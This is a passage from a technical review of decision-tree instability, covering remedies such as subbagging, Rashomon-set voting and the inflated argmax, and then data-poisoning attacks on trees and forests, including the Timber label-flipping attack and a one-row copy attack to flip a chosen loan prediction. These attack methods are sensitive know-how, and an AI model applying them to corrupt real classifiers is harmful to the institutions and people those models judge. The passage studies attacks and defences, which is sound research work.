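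Even if the tests stay fixed, 1/v is the wrong limit unless all leaves are equally likely. If a share pₖ of cases reaches leaf k, a training example and a new case land in the same leaf with probability Σ pₖ², which equals 1/v when the shares are equal and is larger otherwise. Suppose one leaf receives 90 per cent of the cases, with two equally likely labels assigned at random, and 1,000 small leaves share the rest. With 10,000 training examples, deleting one at random reverses the majority in the large leaf about 0.38 per cent of the time. Each reversal changes the predicted label for 90 per cent of new cases, so a deletion changes about 0.34 per cent of predictions on average, more than three times the claimed limit of 0.1 per cent.

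Arsov and colleagues also measured stability, using only 20 artificial training examples. The average change in loss fell from 0.048 for trees listed as having 8 leaves to 0.026 for trees listed as having 256. This fits their claim that larger trees are more stable, but 20 examples cannot fill 256 leaves, so the larger leaf counts were presumably limits on tree size.

They make the same 1/v claim about the loss on the deleted example itself, but the changes they measured are far above that limit. The change was 0.90 for 8 leaves, where 1/v is 0.125, and still 0.55 in the row for 256. These figures are for the worst of the 20 examples, so they are higher than an average would be. A large change is still to be expected, because a fully grown tree can memorise an example's label and lose it when that example is deleted. If the labels are random coin tosses and no two examples have the same features,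 the tree gets every training example right, but after a deletion it gets the deleted example wrong half the time. The average change is then 0.5, however many leaves the tree has.

The claim that larger trees are more stable also conflicts with other evidence. Arsov and colleagues take a one-split tree's limit of 1/2 as a sign that it is unstable, but this is an upper limit, and the actual instability may be lower. If the root has a wide split margin, deleting one example changes nothing. In the survival experiments, the small trees that ctree built from 100 examples were the most stable. When Edelhertz and colleagues trained a tree on the cause-of-death data under much stricter complexity limits, the highest instability for any test case fell from 0.158 to 0.004, but accuracy fell from 57 to 41 per cent.

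## What makes trees more stable, and at what cost?

Most other remedies reduce accuracy less than strict limits on a tree's complexity do. Some average the predictions of many trees, and others change how the program chooses a single tree.

A few settings improve stability with almost no drawback. *Is Model Instability just Noise to be Tolerated* recommends Gini impurity over entropy, because the logarithm in entropy exaggerates small changes in rare classes. If one member of a pure group of 50 changes class, Gini impurity rises from 0 to 0.039, about 8 per cent of its maximum, while entropy rises from 0 to 0.141, or 14 per cent. The study also recommends a minimum of three examples per leaf, as a compromise between stability, readability and the quality of the results. Its four recommended settings together cut the standard deviation of the prediction error by 22 per cent and improved the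 results, but the trees were hardly more alike in structure, so keeping the same tests after each retraining requires a different remedy.

### How averaging limits the influence of one example

Bagging averages trees trained on resamples of the data, called bags. Subbagging uses smaller bags drawn without replacement, often half the size of the data. With half-size bags, each training example is missing from half of them, so deleting it can't affect the trees trained on those bags.

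The ten-case example has 252 possible bags of five cases. Suppose a program trains a one-split tree on each bag, breaking ties between splits in favour of A and ties between labels in favour of minus. For a new case with A=1 and B=0, 178 of the 252 trees (71 per cent) vote plus. Deleting case 9 changes the single tree's prediction to minus, but 68 of the 126 trees trained without case 9 (54 per cent) vote plus, so the ensemble still predicts plus. After any other deletion, about 62 per cent or more of the remaining trees vote plus. Subbagging therefore lowers the instability for this new case from 0.1 to 0.

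*Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability* (2023), by Soloff, Barber and Willett, proves a general limit. Let F(x) be the average output over all possible bags, on a scale from 0 to 1, let F₋ᵢ(x) be the same average after someone deletes example i, and let p be the share of bags that contain a given example. Then

(1/n) Σ (F(x) − F₋ᵢ(x))² ≤ p / (4(n − 1)(1 − p))

for any learning method and any data. With half-size bags and 1,000 examples, the limit is about 0.00025. For the ten cases it is 0.028. The actual value there is 0.012, compared with 0.1 for the single tree.

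The limit holds because a tree's vote cannot depend strongly on every example. Deleting example i changes the average vote by p, the fraction of bags that contain i, times the difference between the mean vote of those bags and the mean vote of the rest. If the vote depends mostly on whether a bag contains example 9, it can depend only a little on whether the bag contains example 5. With half-size bags, the squared changes for all n examples add up to at most about 0.25 for any n, so their average shrinks as n grows.

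The proof covers deleting one example. *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) extends it to several deletions and treats random forests as a form of bagging.

The same mechanism affects accuracy. According to a theory by Yves Grandvalet, which Edelhertz and colleagues use to interpret their results, bagging evens out the influence of the training examples. This improves accuracy when the most influential examples are outliers, as they often are, but it can make predictions worse when those examples carry real information.

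### When averaging makes a tree less stable

The cause-of-death data come from India, Mexico, Tanzania and the Philippines. Edelhertz and colleagues sorted the deaths into five broad groups of causes and held back the records from Dar es Salaam for testing. They compared ordinary models with subbagged versions that used 500 bags, each with half the training data. They measured instability by deleting one training example at a time. The table shows the results before and after subbagging.

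| Model | Accuracy | Average instability | Highest instability for one test case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.568 → 0.547 | 0.002 → 0.013 | 0.158 → 0.914 |
| Tree with strict complexity limits | 0.414 → 0.499 | 0.000 → 0.003 | 0.004 → 0.794 |
| Boosted trees | 0.542 → 0.568 | 0.159 → 0.003 | 1.000 → 0.826 |

Subbagging improved the unstable boosted trees on every measure, but it made the ordinary tree less accurate and less stable. It made the tree with strict limits more accurate but less stable.

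These results are consistent with the proof, which assumes an average over all possible bags. A real program draws a limited number, and a new draw gives a slightly different average. If the trees are evenly divided on a case, the vote share typically varies by about 2.2 percentage points between one set of 500 bags and the next, which is enough to reverse a close vote. Edelhertz and colleagues checked this explanation with naive Bayes, a simple classifier based on probabilities. Redrawing the bags without changing the training data caused almost the same instability as deleting an example.

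Adding more bags helps only slowly. Going from 500 to 2,500 cuts the typical variation in an even vote from 2.2 percentage points to 1, and some cases have votes closer to even than that. In the naive Bayes test, the highest instability was 0.980 with 500 bags and 0.985 with 2,500. The guarantee for B bags includes an extra term, 16e²/B, which is about 0.24 with 500 bags. The term for the deleted example is only 0.00016 for the cause-of-death data, and the two would be equal at about 720,000 bags. The extra term is an upper limit, and the real noise was much smaller, but the guarantee is almost uninformative for an ensemble of ordinary size.

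The noise matters less when the data change more. When Edelhertz and colleagues replaced the cause-of-death training set with bootstrap samples, subbagging reduced the ordinary tree's average instability from 0.317 to 0.125. A bank that occasionally corrects one record might therefore do better with a single tree, while one that retrains on a new batch of customers each year would probably gain from subbagging.

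### A vote among trees that fit almost equally well

Each tree in a subbagged ensemble is trained on only part of the data. As an alternative, Edelhertz and colleagues tested a vote over the Rashomon set, which contains only trees that fit the whole training set well.

On the home-equity data, the program removed duplicate patterns of predictions and sorted the 347 distinct ones into 50 groups of similar patterns. It gave each group, rather than each tree, one vote so that a pattern shared by hundreds of trees would not dominate.

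| Data | Change to the training data | Single tree | Subbagging | Rashomon vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity loans | 1,000 of 7,844 rows deleted | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Repeat offending (COMPAS) | Bootstrap resample | 0.091 | 0.067 | 0.052 |
| Artificial data | 25 of 204 rows deleted | 0.275 | 0.033 | 0.080 |

The figures are averages over test cases. On the loan data, both methods cut average instability to about an eighth and kept accuracy at 86 per cent. They did little for the least stable applicant, whose instability fell from 0.590 to 0.555 with subbagging and rose to 0.615 with the vote. On the artificial data, accuracy rose from 78 per cent to about 97 per cent with either method, but that dataset was built to have many competing trees.

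The vote is more stable because deleting rows doesn't change the trees themselves. It changes each tree's error, and therefore which trees qualify for the set, but a tree that qualifies both before and after the deletion makes the same predictions. Voting helps only if the trees disagree on some cases. A tree based on yearly income and another based on monthly salary would make nearly identical predictions. If the best tree is already stable, the few trees that enter or leave the set can make the vote less stable than that tree alone.

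Edelhertz and colleagues don't regard the vote as a general replacement for subbagging, because they found no case where it was clearly better overall.

### Returning two labels in close cases

Neither kind of ensemble can reliably give the same label to a case that lies almost exactly between two labels. If the average probabilities are 51 per cent for "repays" and 49 per cent for "defaults", a shift of just over one percentage point reverses the answer. *Building a stable classifier with the inflated argmax* (2024), also by Soloff, Barber and Willett, describes a method that lets the classifier return both labels in such cases.

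The usual rule, called the argmax, returns the label with the highest probability. The inflated argmax returns every label that could take a clear lead after a small change in the probabilities. If w is the list of probabilities, it returns

{j : dist(w, Rⱼ) < ε}

where Rⱼ contains all lists in which label j leads by at least ε/√2, dist is the ordinary straight-line distance, and ε sets how generous the rule is. With two labels, this means returning both whenever their probabilities differ by less than ε/√2. For ε = 0.05 the cut-off is about 3.5 percentage points. A result of 51 to 49 then gives both labels, and so does 49 to 51, while 60 to 40 gives one.

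The inflated argmax works best on top of bagging, because it can absorb only small changes in the predicted probabilities. In a single tree, deleting a training example can make a leaf's probabilities jump past the cut-off. When Edelhertz and colleagues added the inflated argmax on the cause-of-death data, the single tree's highest instability stayed at 0.158. The subbagged tree's highest instability fell from 0.914 to 0.190, and its average instability fell below 0.001.

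The drawback is that the subbagged tree sometimes returned more than one label, averaging 1.035 per case. It gave the correct label alone in 53.5 per cent of cases, down from 54.7, though its answer included the correct label in 56.5 per cent. A bank could pass cases with more than one label to a loan officer, but a system that must decide automatically still needs a way to choose between them.

Part of the gain also depends on how answers with two labels are scored. The figures above count "repays" and "repays or defaults" as full agreement, because the second answer contains the first. A stricter measure divides the number of shared labels by the number of distinct labels across both answers, which gives 0.5 for this pair. For a subbagged neural network, the inflated argmax reduced average instability from 0.011 to below 0.001 on the lenient measure. On the strict measure, average instability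 with the inflated argmax was 0.012, so the average did not improve, but the highest instability still fell from 0.908 to 0.493.

### Keeping a single tree

A customer or an auditor can't read an ensemble of 500 trees from root to leaf as they could a single tree, because each tree has its own tests and the prediction is an average over 500 paths. Breiman wrote that "stabilization by averaging is not a panacea", and two later methods try to make a single tree more stable instead.

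Bertsimas and Digalakis, in *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*, train many trees and pick one that resembles the others. They had hospitals in mind, where a model learns from a small set of patients and someone retrains it when more records arrive. Their procedure imitates this:

1. Divide the training data at random into two batches.
2. Train a collection of trees on bootstrap samples of the first batch, with different depths and minimum leaf sizes.
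3. Train a second collection in the same way on bootstrap samples of all the training data.
4. For each tree in the second collection, calculate its average distance from the trees in the first and measure its accuracy on held-out data.
5. Discard every tree that another one beats on distance or accuracy without being worse on the other.
6. Choose among the rest, for example by taking the smallest distance among trees whose accuracy is close to the best.

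To calculate the distance between two trees, the program describes each path from root to leaf by its label and the range of values it allows for each feature. It pairs the paths of one tree with those of the other to minimize the total difference, and adds a penalty for unpaired paths. The order of the tests along a path does not affect the distance.

In data on sarcoma, a rare cancer, an ordinary tree trained on half the patients had depth 4 and used five features. Retrained on all the patients, it had depth 2 and used two features. The distance between these two trees was 11.21 per cent of the maximum. The trees chosen by the new method used the same features both times, with one threshold slightly changed, and the distance between them was 0.18 per cent of the maximum.

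Across six medical datasets, Bertsimas and Digalakis compared the most accurate and the most stable of the trees left after step 5. The most stable tree was on average 38 per cent closer to the first collection and had 44 nodes instead of 56, but its AUC was 0.76 instead of 0.80. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

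The 38 per cent figure compares two trees from the new method, so it does not measure the gain over ordinary CART. It also uses the same distance measure that the method used to select the stable tree. The method has no guarantee and assumes that a tree close to many others will stay similar after retraining. Still, the stable tree had a higher average AUC than an ordinary cross-validated tree on three of the six datasets, so the loss of accuracy may be small in practice.

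Hara and Yoshida (2023), in *Average Sensitivity of Decision Tree Learning*, change how the program chooses a split. In their example, one split classifies 90 training examples correctly and another 89, so a greedy program picks the first. Removing a few examples changes the scores to 85 and 86, so the program picks the second and builds a different tree.

Their program chooses at random, and better splits have a higher chance. The probability of choosing a split is proportional to

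exp(λ × score), with λ = 2 log(number of candidates) / (ε × best score)

where the score is the number of examples classified correctly and ε controls how much accuracy the user is willing to risk. With 1,000 candidates and ε = 0.5, and leaving aside splits with much lower scores, the chance of choosing the first split falls from 58 to 42 per cent when the examples disappear. With the greedy rule it falls from 100 per cent to zero.

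Random choice alone would not give a stable tree, because two runs on the same data could differ. The program therefore reuses the same sequence of random numbers every time it trains:

1. Pick a candidate split at random.
2. Draw a number between 0 and 1.
3. Accept the split if its probability is above that number, and otherwise return to step 1.

If the program picks the first split and draws 0.3, it accepts the split both before and after the removal, since 0.58 and 0.42 are both above 0.3. The results can differ only if a draw falls between the old and new probabilities. In this example, the two runs end with different splits about 16 per cent of the time.

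Hara and Yoshida prove that the average change in the tree after one random deletion is at most of the order of

B × 2ᴮ × log(number of candidates) / (εn)

where B is the maximum depth. Doubling the data halves this limit, and each additional level of depth more than doubles it. In the practical version, the expected score of the chosen split is at least 1 − ε times the best score. Taken literally, ε = 0.3 could cost 30 per cent of the correctly classified training examples, but the measured losses were much smaller.

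When a random tenth of the breast cancer training data was removed, with ε = 0.3, the new program produced exactly the original tree in 72 of 100 trials and the greedy program in 10. Stability improved only when ε was above 0.1, where training accuracy also began to fall. On the larger datasets, test accuracy usually fell only slightly. On one of them, with trees of depth 10, the greedy trees were both less stable and less accurate, possibly because they overfitted.

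The two studies measure the distance between trees so differently that their percentages can't be compared. For the two fully grown trees in the ten-case example, with ties going to minus, Bertsimas and Digalakis' measure gives a distance of 3 per cent of the maximum when A and B are yes/no categories. Hara and Yoshida count all the nodes below the point where two trees first differ, which gives 71 per cent. They prefer this stricter measure because a reader can't easily see when two trees with different tests are equivalent.

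### Random changes and chosen changes

Hara and Yoshida's method and bagging both have guarantees about what happens when a random training example is deleted. Barber and Samworth (2026), in *Algorithmic stability via ensembling*, explain that such a guarantee describes an average over possible deletions, even if an adversary chose the whole dataset, because the deleted example is still picked at random.

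Suppose each tree is trained on a bag containing a random half of 1,000 training examples, and predicts plus for a certain applicant exactly when its bag contains example 1. Half the trees then vote plus. Deleting example 1 reduces that share to zero, while deleting any other example leaves it unchanged. Averaged over the 1,000 possible deletions, the squared change in the share is 0.25/1,000 = 0.00025, which is just within the limit proved for bagging. A random deletion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of affecting this applicant, but an attacker who knows the data can do so every time by deleting example 1.

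Deleting a chosen example can move the vote share by as much as p, the share of bags that contain it. With half-size bags, that is 50 percentage points, however large the dataset. Barber and Samworth make the same comparison with privacy methods, which try to hide whether any particular example was in the data. The privacy argument limits the squared change to p², or 0.25, which is a thousand times the average limit for 1,000 examples. Some defences against poisoning use much smaller bags to reduce p.

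An attacker who controls a group of similar examples can also get at least one of them into the training data of nearly every tree. If the group has ten examples, a half-size bag leaves out all ten less than once in a thousand times. Edelhertz and colleagues mention this weakness as a likely reason subbagging sometimes fails to help against large changes.

Barber and Samworth extend the theory to other changes and other ways of averaging. Their main theorem limits the average change in an ensemble's output by how well the random resampling or added noise hides the difference between the original and the altered data. The learning method doesn't enter into it. For example, if s randomly chosen values out of n are corrupted, a program can add random noise to all the values many times and average the results. With values between −1 and 1 and normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ,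 the average squared change is at most

s(exp(4s/σ²) − 1) / (4n)

With 1,000 values, one of them corrupted, and σ = 2, this is about 0.0004. With ten corrupted values and the same σ, it is about 55, which is too large to be informative about an output between 0 and 1. Raising σ to 6.3 reduces it to 0.004, but the noise is then several times larger than the data. The theory does not establish how much accuracy remains, and Barber and Samworth list this trade-off as an open question. As with deletions, the theory assumes that the positions of the corrupted values are random.

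Experiments cannot fill the gap, because they also test mostly random changes. Barber and Samworth cite proofs that it is impossible to certify an arbitrary algorithm as stable from limited data. Even when the measured average instability is low, an attacker may still be able to change labels. The single cause-of-death tree had an average instability of 0.002 with 6,115 training examples, which means that deleting any one of about 12 examples would change the label of an average test case. For the least stable case, the number is about 970. A single tree of this size trains quickly, so an attacker who has the data could find these examples by trying every deletion, one at a time.

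## How can an attacker make a tree less accurate through its training data?

An availability attack needs many changes that work together to lower the model's accuracy in general, while trying every change one at a time can only reveal the single most harmful one. In the version that researchers have studied most for trees, the attacker can flip the labels of up to k training examples but change nothing else. This is realistic wherever outsiders supply the labels. For example, someone can give products false ratings, or open an email account and report spam as legitimate mail to a filter that learns from its users. The hard part is finding which k labels to flip to lower accuracy the most.

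### Why the usual methods fail on trees

Against smooth models such as logistic regression, attackers can use calculus. They look for altered training data D′ that maximise

L(V, θ(D′))

where θ(D′) stands for the weights that the model learns from D′, and L is its error on a set of cases V. If the weights move smoothly as the data change, the attacker can calculate which small change raises the error fastest, make it, and repeat. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, describes a method of this kind that works on several linear models even when the attacker cannot see inside them.

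An attacker can't rely on following a slope to find damaging changes to a tree's training data, because the tree's predictions stay the same and then jump. In the ten-case example, suppose the label of case 5 changes gradually from plus to minus, so that at stage t it counts as t of a minus example and 1 − t of a plus example. The one-split tree tests A and makes the same predictions until t reaches about 0.60, when it switches to testing B and three of the ten predictions change at once. The slope is zero everywhere else, so the attacker can't tell from it how close the jump is or whether there is one.

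Trying every possible set of flips would take too long. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 examples out of 1,000, so a computer that trained and tested a million trees per second would need more than eight billion years to try them all.

A greedy search takes far less computation. The attacker flips one label, retrains the tree, records the accuracy, restores the label and moves on to the next example. After trying them all, the attacker keeps the flip that lowered accuracy the most and starts another round. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) introduced an attack of this type, which *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) describes as aimed at linear classifiers. The search trains about 10,000 trees to choose 10 flips among 1,000 examples, and 2.5 million to choose 500 flips among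 5,000.

Like greedy tree learning, a greedy attack can miss good combinations of label flips. A leaf with three examples, all labeled plus, keeps its label after one flip and loses it after two, so the first flip looks useless when the attacker tests it alone. The damage from a greedy attack is therefore a lower limit on what the best set of flips could do.

### How Timber uses a tree's instability

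In *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori (2025) made the greedy search faster by retraining only the part of the tree that a flipped label can affect. They describe Timber as the first white-box poisoning attack designed for decision trees.

Calzavara and colleagues call an example stable at a node if flipping its label would leave the best split there unchanged. Checking this takes little computation, because a split's score depends only on how many plus and minus examples fall on each side. Each split therefore has only four kinds of flip to check, of a plus or a minus example on the left or the right. While training the tree, the program calculates each candidate split's score after each kind of flip. It then compares the best split with the others and marks as stable every example whose flip would not make another split the best. The program uses entropy,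 but they say the method needs little change for Gini impurity.

To test a flip of one case, the program follows that case down the tree to the first node where it is unstable, or to a leaf if there is no such node, and retrains from there. At the root of the ten-case tree, cases 5 and 9 are unstable and the other eight are stable. To test a flip of case 5, the program must retrain the whole tree. Case 8 goes to the A=0 side, a leaf with four cases, so the program retrains only that leaf, using four cases instead of ten.

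These marks show exactly which single label flips would replace the test at each node, including cases where a tie would go to another split. They cover only one flip at a time, so the program has to update them after every flip that the attacker keeps. They also don't show how much damage a flip would do, since a new test may give the same predictions as the old one. To find out, the program still has to retrain the affected part of the tree and measure its accuracy.

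Timber always does exactly as much damage as the plain greedy search. It is faster because a flip rarely changes the test at the root, but often changes one in a small node further down. Calzavara and colleagues also tested a variant with early stopping, which accepts the first flip that lowers accuracy at all. This variant tries the examples with the smallest affected subtrees first, since those are the quickest to test. The table shows how long each attack took to flip 10 per cent of the training labels.

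| Data | Plain greedy | Timber | Plain greedy, early stopping | Timber, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2 | over 10 h | 1 h 41 min | 3 h 8 min | 29 min |
| Wine | 3 h 21 min | 2 h 59 min | 1 h 24 min | 1 h 15 min |
| Spambase | 6 h 55 min | 3 h 7 min | 1 h 12 min | 15 min |
| Breast-Cancer | 2 min 38 s | 3 min 23 s | 55 s | 37 s |

On Musk2 and Spambase, an average of more than 60 per cent of the examples needed retraining on less than half the data. On Wine the figure was below 30 per cent, so the method saved little time. Breast-Cancer is so small that drawing the map made the full search slower, though the map still saved a few seconds with early stopping.

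### How much damage the flips did

Calzavara and colleagues attacked random forests, since people rarely use single trees when they want accuracy. The method also works on forests because a forest trains its trees independently, so the program can draw a map for each tree and measure the damage to the whole forest. The attacker knew the training data, the algorithm and its settings, and could flip 1 to 10 per cent of the training labels, all in the positive class. Calzavara and colleagues regard 10 per cent as an upper limit for realistic attacks.

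They report results mainly as F1 scores. If TP is the number of positive cases that the model finds, FN the number it misses and FP the number of false alarms, then

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The score is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that finds no positive cases. The table shows the results with 10 per cent of the labels flipped.

| Data | Rows | Trees | F1 before | F1 after Timber | F1 after early stopping | Accuracy before → after Timber |
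|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2 | 6,598 | 7 | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.96 → 0.88 |
| Wine | 6,497 | 14 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.99 → 0.86 |
| Spambase | 4,601 | 15 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.94 → 0.81 |
| Breast-Cancer | 569 | 14 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.96 → 0.71 |

Accuracy and the F1 score show very different results on Musk2, a dataset that records whether molecules have a musky smell. Accuracy fell by only 8 points, to 0.88, but a model that never predicts musk would score 0.85. Together, the two scores imply that the poisoned forest found only about a quarter of the musk molecules. A bank that tracked only accuracy could similarly miss that its model had stopped detecting most fraud.

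The budget was also large relative to the positive class. Only about 15 per cent of the Musk2 examples are positive, so flipping 10 per cent of all labels relabels two thirds of the positive class. On Wine, it relabels about 40 per cent. Any model would have trouble recognising musk if two thirds of its musk examples were mislabelled, whether or not its structure was unstable.

An attacker can do some of this damage without knowledge of the trees. Calzavara and colleagues tested two such black-box attacks, Entropy and K-Medoids, which choose all the flips in one round from the training data alone and finish within seconds. Both did less damage than Timber on every dataset, but on Musk2 Entropy lowered the F1 score from 0.88 to 0.49, about 80 per cent of the fall that Timber caused.

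Early stopping did less damage than the full search on three datasets and more on Musk2. Calzavara and colleagues explain the exception by noting that both attacks are greedy and can miss better combinations of flips. But both attacks select flips by accuracy, not F1 score, and both lowered accuracy on Musk2 to 0.88. They were equally effective by that measure, and early stopping happened to leave fewer positive cases detected.

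The attacker chooses flips by measuring accuracy on a set of cases. Calzavara and colleagues define accuracy on the test set and mention no separate data for the attacker, so they appear to have used the same cases to choose the flips and to report the damage. This assumes that the attacker has the test cases and their correct labels. Some of the damage also may not carry over to new cases, because the search can exploit quirks of the test set. This risk is greatest for Breast-Cancer, where the attacker made about 45 flips, each time picking the one that did the most harm on only about 114 test cases. That may help explain why accuracy fell by 25 points there, the largest drop of the four. The attack by Paudice and colleagues measures damage on a separate validation set, which gives a fairer estimate of what an attacker could achieve without access to the test data.

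The forests were also unusual in having at most 15 trees and no bootstrap sampling, so every tree learned from every flipped label. With bootstrap sampling, each flipped label would be missing from about 37 per cent of the trees. The experiments do not show how well the attack works on forests with hundreds of bootstrapped trees, where each trial flip would also take longer to test. On most of the datasets, two general defences recovered only part of the accuracy the small forests had lost.

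### Why random flips do less harm

Calzavara and colleagues also tried flipping labels at random, but left out the results because random flips did poorly compared with their own attacks at this budget. They give no figures for the difference. A short calculation shows why random flips should do worse.

Suppose each plus label in the training data flips with probability a and each minus label with probability b. In a large group where a share p of the labels was plus, the new share is about

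p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

All differences between groups are therefore multiplied by the same factor, 1 − a − b. The reduction in Gini impurity from a split depends on the squares of these differences, so it is multiplied by (1 − a − b)² for every candidate split, and the ranking of the splits does not change. If 10 per cent of all labels flip at random, each split margin falls to 64 per cent of its former size.

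Flipped labels can do more damage when an attacker chooses them, because they all push in the same direction, while most random flips cancel out. In the bank's table of 1,000 applicants, the split margin at the root is 0.02. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of the labels at random, the margin falls to about 0.019. If an attacker chooses the same number of labels to flip, the earlier bound allows the margin to move by up to 0.04, which could be enough to replace the root split.

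The calculation is reliable only for large nodes. In a node with 31 examples, a 10 per cent error rate means about three wrong labels, and by chance they may all favour the same split. Random errors can therefore still change the lower parts of a tree.

Choosing which labels to flip also helps the attacker when the tree's tests stay the same. Suppose 1,000 training examples fill 200 leaves with five examples each, and all the examples in a leaf have the same label. The attacker must flip three labels in a leaf to reverse its prediction. If the attacker flips 100 labels at random, fewer than two leaves on average will receive three or more flips, so fewer than 1 per cent of the leaves will change their prediction. An attacker who concentrates the 100 flips can reverse 33 leaves, or about 17 per cent.

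Poisoning can change the tree's tests, which is structural instability, or it can leave the tests in place and make incorrect labels the majority in a leaf. Timber finds both kinds of label flip, and its results do not separate them. Changed leaf majorities could explain much of the damage on Musk2, because relabelling two thirds of the positive examples leaves a negative majority even in a large leaf that was entirely positive.

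Average instability under random changes can therefore understate what an attacker can do, and it can also overstate the harm from a particular change. When case 5 flips in the ten-case example, three of the one-split tree's predictions change, but accuracy against the true labels falls only from nine correct to eight. Cases 5 and 9 become wrong, while case 10, which the old tree got wrong, becomes right. A small change in the training data can thus produce a tree that gives many people different answers but is almost as accurate. An availability attacker gains little from such a change and needs flips that produce a much less accurate tree.

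Forests also lost little accuracy in experiments on other data, where the label flips were not tailored to the trees. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) flipped between 5 and 20 per cent of the labels in MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, two sets of small images with ten classes each. The random forest lost at most 0.75 percentage points of accuracy, much less than two linear models. With ten classes, wrong labels spread over the other nine rarely outvote the right one, so the result may not apply to a bank that uses only two classes.

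*On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning* (2022) found that forests lost more accuracy as the share of flipped labels rose, and that their accuracy varied considerably between the four datasets tested. Calzavara and colleagues report that these experiments used budgets of 10 to 30 per cent, which they consider unrealistic.

Chosen label flips can do more damage than random ones in other models too. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* describes a 2011 experiment that compared the two on support vector machines, which separate classes with the widest possible gap. Carefully chosen flips did damage even when the training method was designed to tolerate wrong labels. A tree's instability gives the attacker extra opportunities, but smooth models also depend on some training examples more than others.

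### Boosted trees

Timber does not extend easily to boosted trees, where each tree corrects the errors of those before it. A flipped label that changes an early tree also changes what every later tree has to learn, so Timber can't retrain one small subtree and keep the rest, and it loses its speed advantage. An attacker can still use the plain greedy search on boosted trees in principle, but must retrain the whole sequence for every trial flip.

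Attackers can also choose flips without looking at the trees. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) altered training data in ways designed to expose weaknesses in foundation models, and trained XGBoost and an ordinary neural network on the same data for comparison. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost on average over 24 datasets. TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 are foundation models.

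| Change to the training data | XGBoost | Neural network | TabPFNv2 | TabICLv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the labels of points that lie closest to the others | 4.8 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| Flip the labels of points near the class boundary | 2.3 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Add 50 per cent more rows, filled with noise | 1.6 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Add a mislabelled example at the centre of a class | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

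Flipping the labels of central points lowered XGBoost's accuracy more than that of any other model in the comparison. The 95 per cent interval for its drop runs from 3.4 to 6.1 percentage points and slightly overlaps the neural network's, so the ranking is not certain. On a larger set of 49 datasets, the same attack lowered XGBoost's accuracy from 0.828 to 0.782 and TabPFNv2's from 0.854 to 0.828.

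Central points lie in dense parts of the data, so the flipped labels are likely to be close together, where they can outnumber correct ones. Many test cases also fall in these regions. Near the class boundary, labels are already mixed and predictions are less certain even without an attack, which may be why flips there lower XGBoost's accuracy only about half as much.

These losses are smaller than those Timber caused, but the two studies used different data and different rules for choosing flips, so we can't conclude that boosted trees resist poisoning better than forests. Biloš and colleagues chose points by their position in the data, without using XGBoost's structure, so an attacker who searched for flips that harm a particular boosted model could probably do more damage. The earlier results on causes of death are another reason for caution, because deleting one training example changed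 far more of the boosted trees' predictions than of a single tree's. Many of those changes may not have reduced accuracy, but when one example can affect so many predictions, an attacker with enough computing power has many more flips worth trying.

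## How can an attacker change one chosen prediction or plant a hidden trigger?

Timber changed up to 10 per cent of the training labels to lower a forest's accuracy, but an attacker who wants to change a single prediction may need only one training row. Suppose someone plans to apply for a loan next year and expects a refusal. If they can add a record to the bank's training data that exactly matches their future application and is labelled "repays", the next model may approve them.

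### One copied row

Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested this attack on 30 two-class datasets with only numerical features and between 432 and 2,400 training rows. For each target case, he replaced a randomly chosen training row with an exact copy of the target that had the wrong label. He then retrained the model and checked whether its prediction for the target had flipped, counting only targets that the model had classified correctly before the attack. He also tested the attack with more copies.

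| Model | Targets flipped by one copy | By three copies | By five copies | AUC without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 98.7% | 99% | 99% | 0.922 |
| CatBoost | 52% | 93% | 99% | 0.930 |
| Logistic regression | 1.8% | 5% | 9% | 0.885 |

As a control, he repeated the experiment with correctly labeled copies. These flipped no predictions in any of the three models, so the damage comes from the wrong label and not from the copy itself.

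Logistic regression was the most resistant of the three but also the least accurate. One copy typically changed its predicted probability for the true label by only 0.003. It did much worse on a table of credit card transactions, where five copies flipped 56 per cent of the targets. That training data contained only four genuine cases of the rarer class, so five copies with that label outnumbered them. A bank with few confirmed frauds in its training data could have the same problem.

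These percentages do not describe trees in general. Alparslan mainly studied two tabular foundation models, TabICL and TabPFN, and chose datasets on which both performed well. One copy flipped 53 per cent of TabICL's predictions and 65 per cent of TabPFN's. He ran every model at its default settings and notes that predictions from more strongly regularised models might flip less often. The attack barely affected other cases, changing the average AUC by at most 0.001, but he reports this only for the foundation models.

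An exact copy is also easy to detect. If the bank compares each new application with the training data before making a prediction, it will find the matching row. This check caught every attack in the experiment, but it also raised false alarms for 2 per cent of unattacked cases on average, and for 29 per cent on a mammography dataset with many identical rows. The bank has to run the check when the application arrives, because it does not know earlier which case the attacker has copied. The check would miss a planted row that only resembles the application.

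### Why a forest follows the copy

Alparslan does not explain why the forest fails so often. The explanation and calculations below are derived from the settings he lists and are not results from his study.

His forest had 100 trees. Each tree learned from a bootstrap sample and grew until its leaves were pure.

1. A bootstrap sample leaves out about 37 per cent of the rows, so the copy is in about 63 per cent of the samples.
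2. In a tree that learned from the copy, the target passes every test the same way the copy does, because their features are identical. Both end in the same leaf.
3. The leaf is pure, so every example in it has the copy's wrong label, and the tree gives that label to the target.

About 63 of the 100 trees therefore vote for the wrong label, a majority even if the other 37 vote correctly. The number varies by about five between forests, so the copy reaches 50 or fewer trees in less than 1 per cent of forests.

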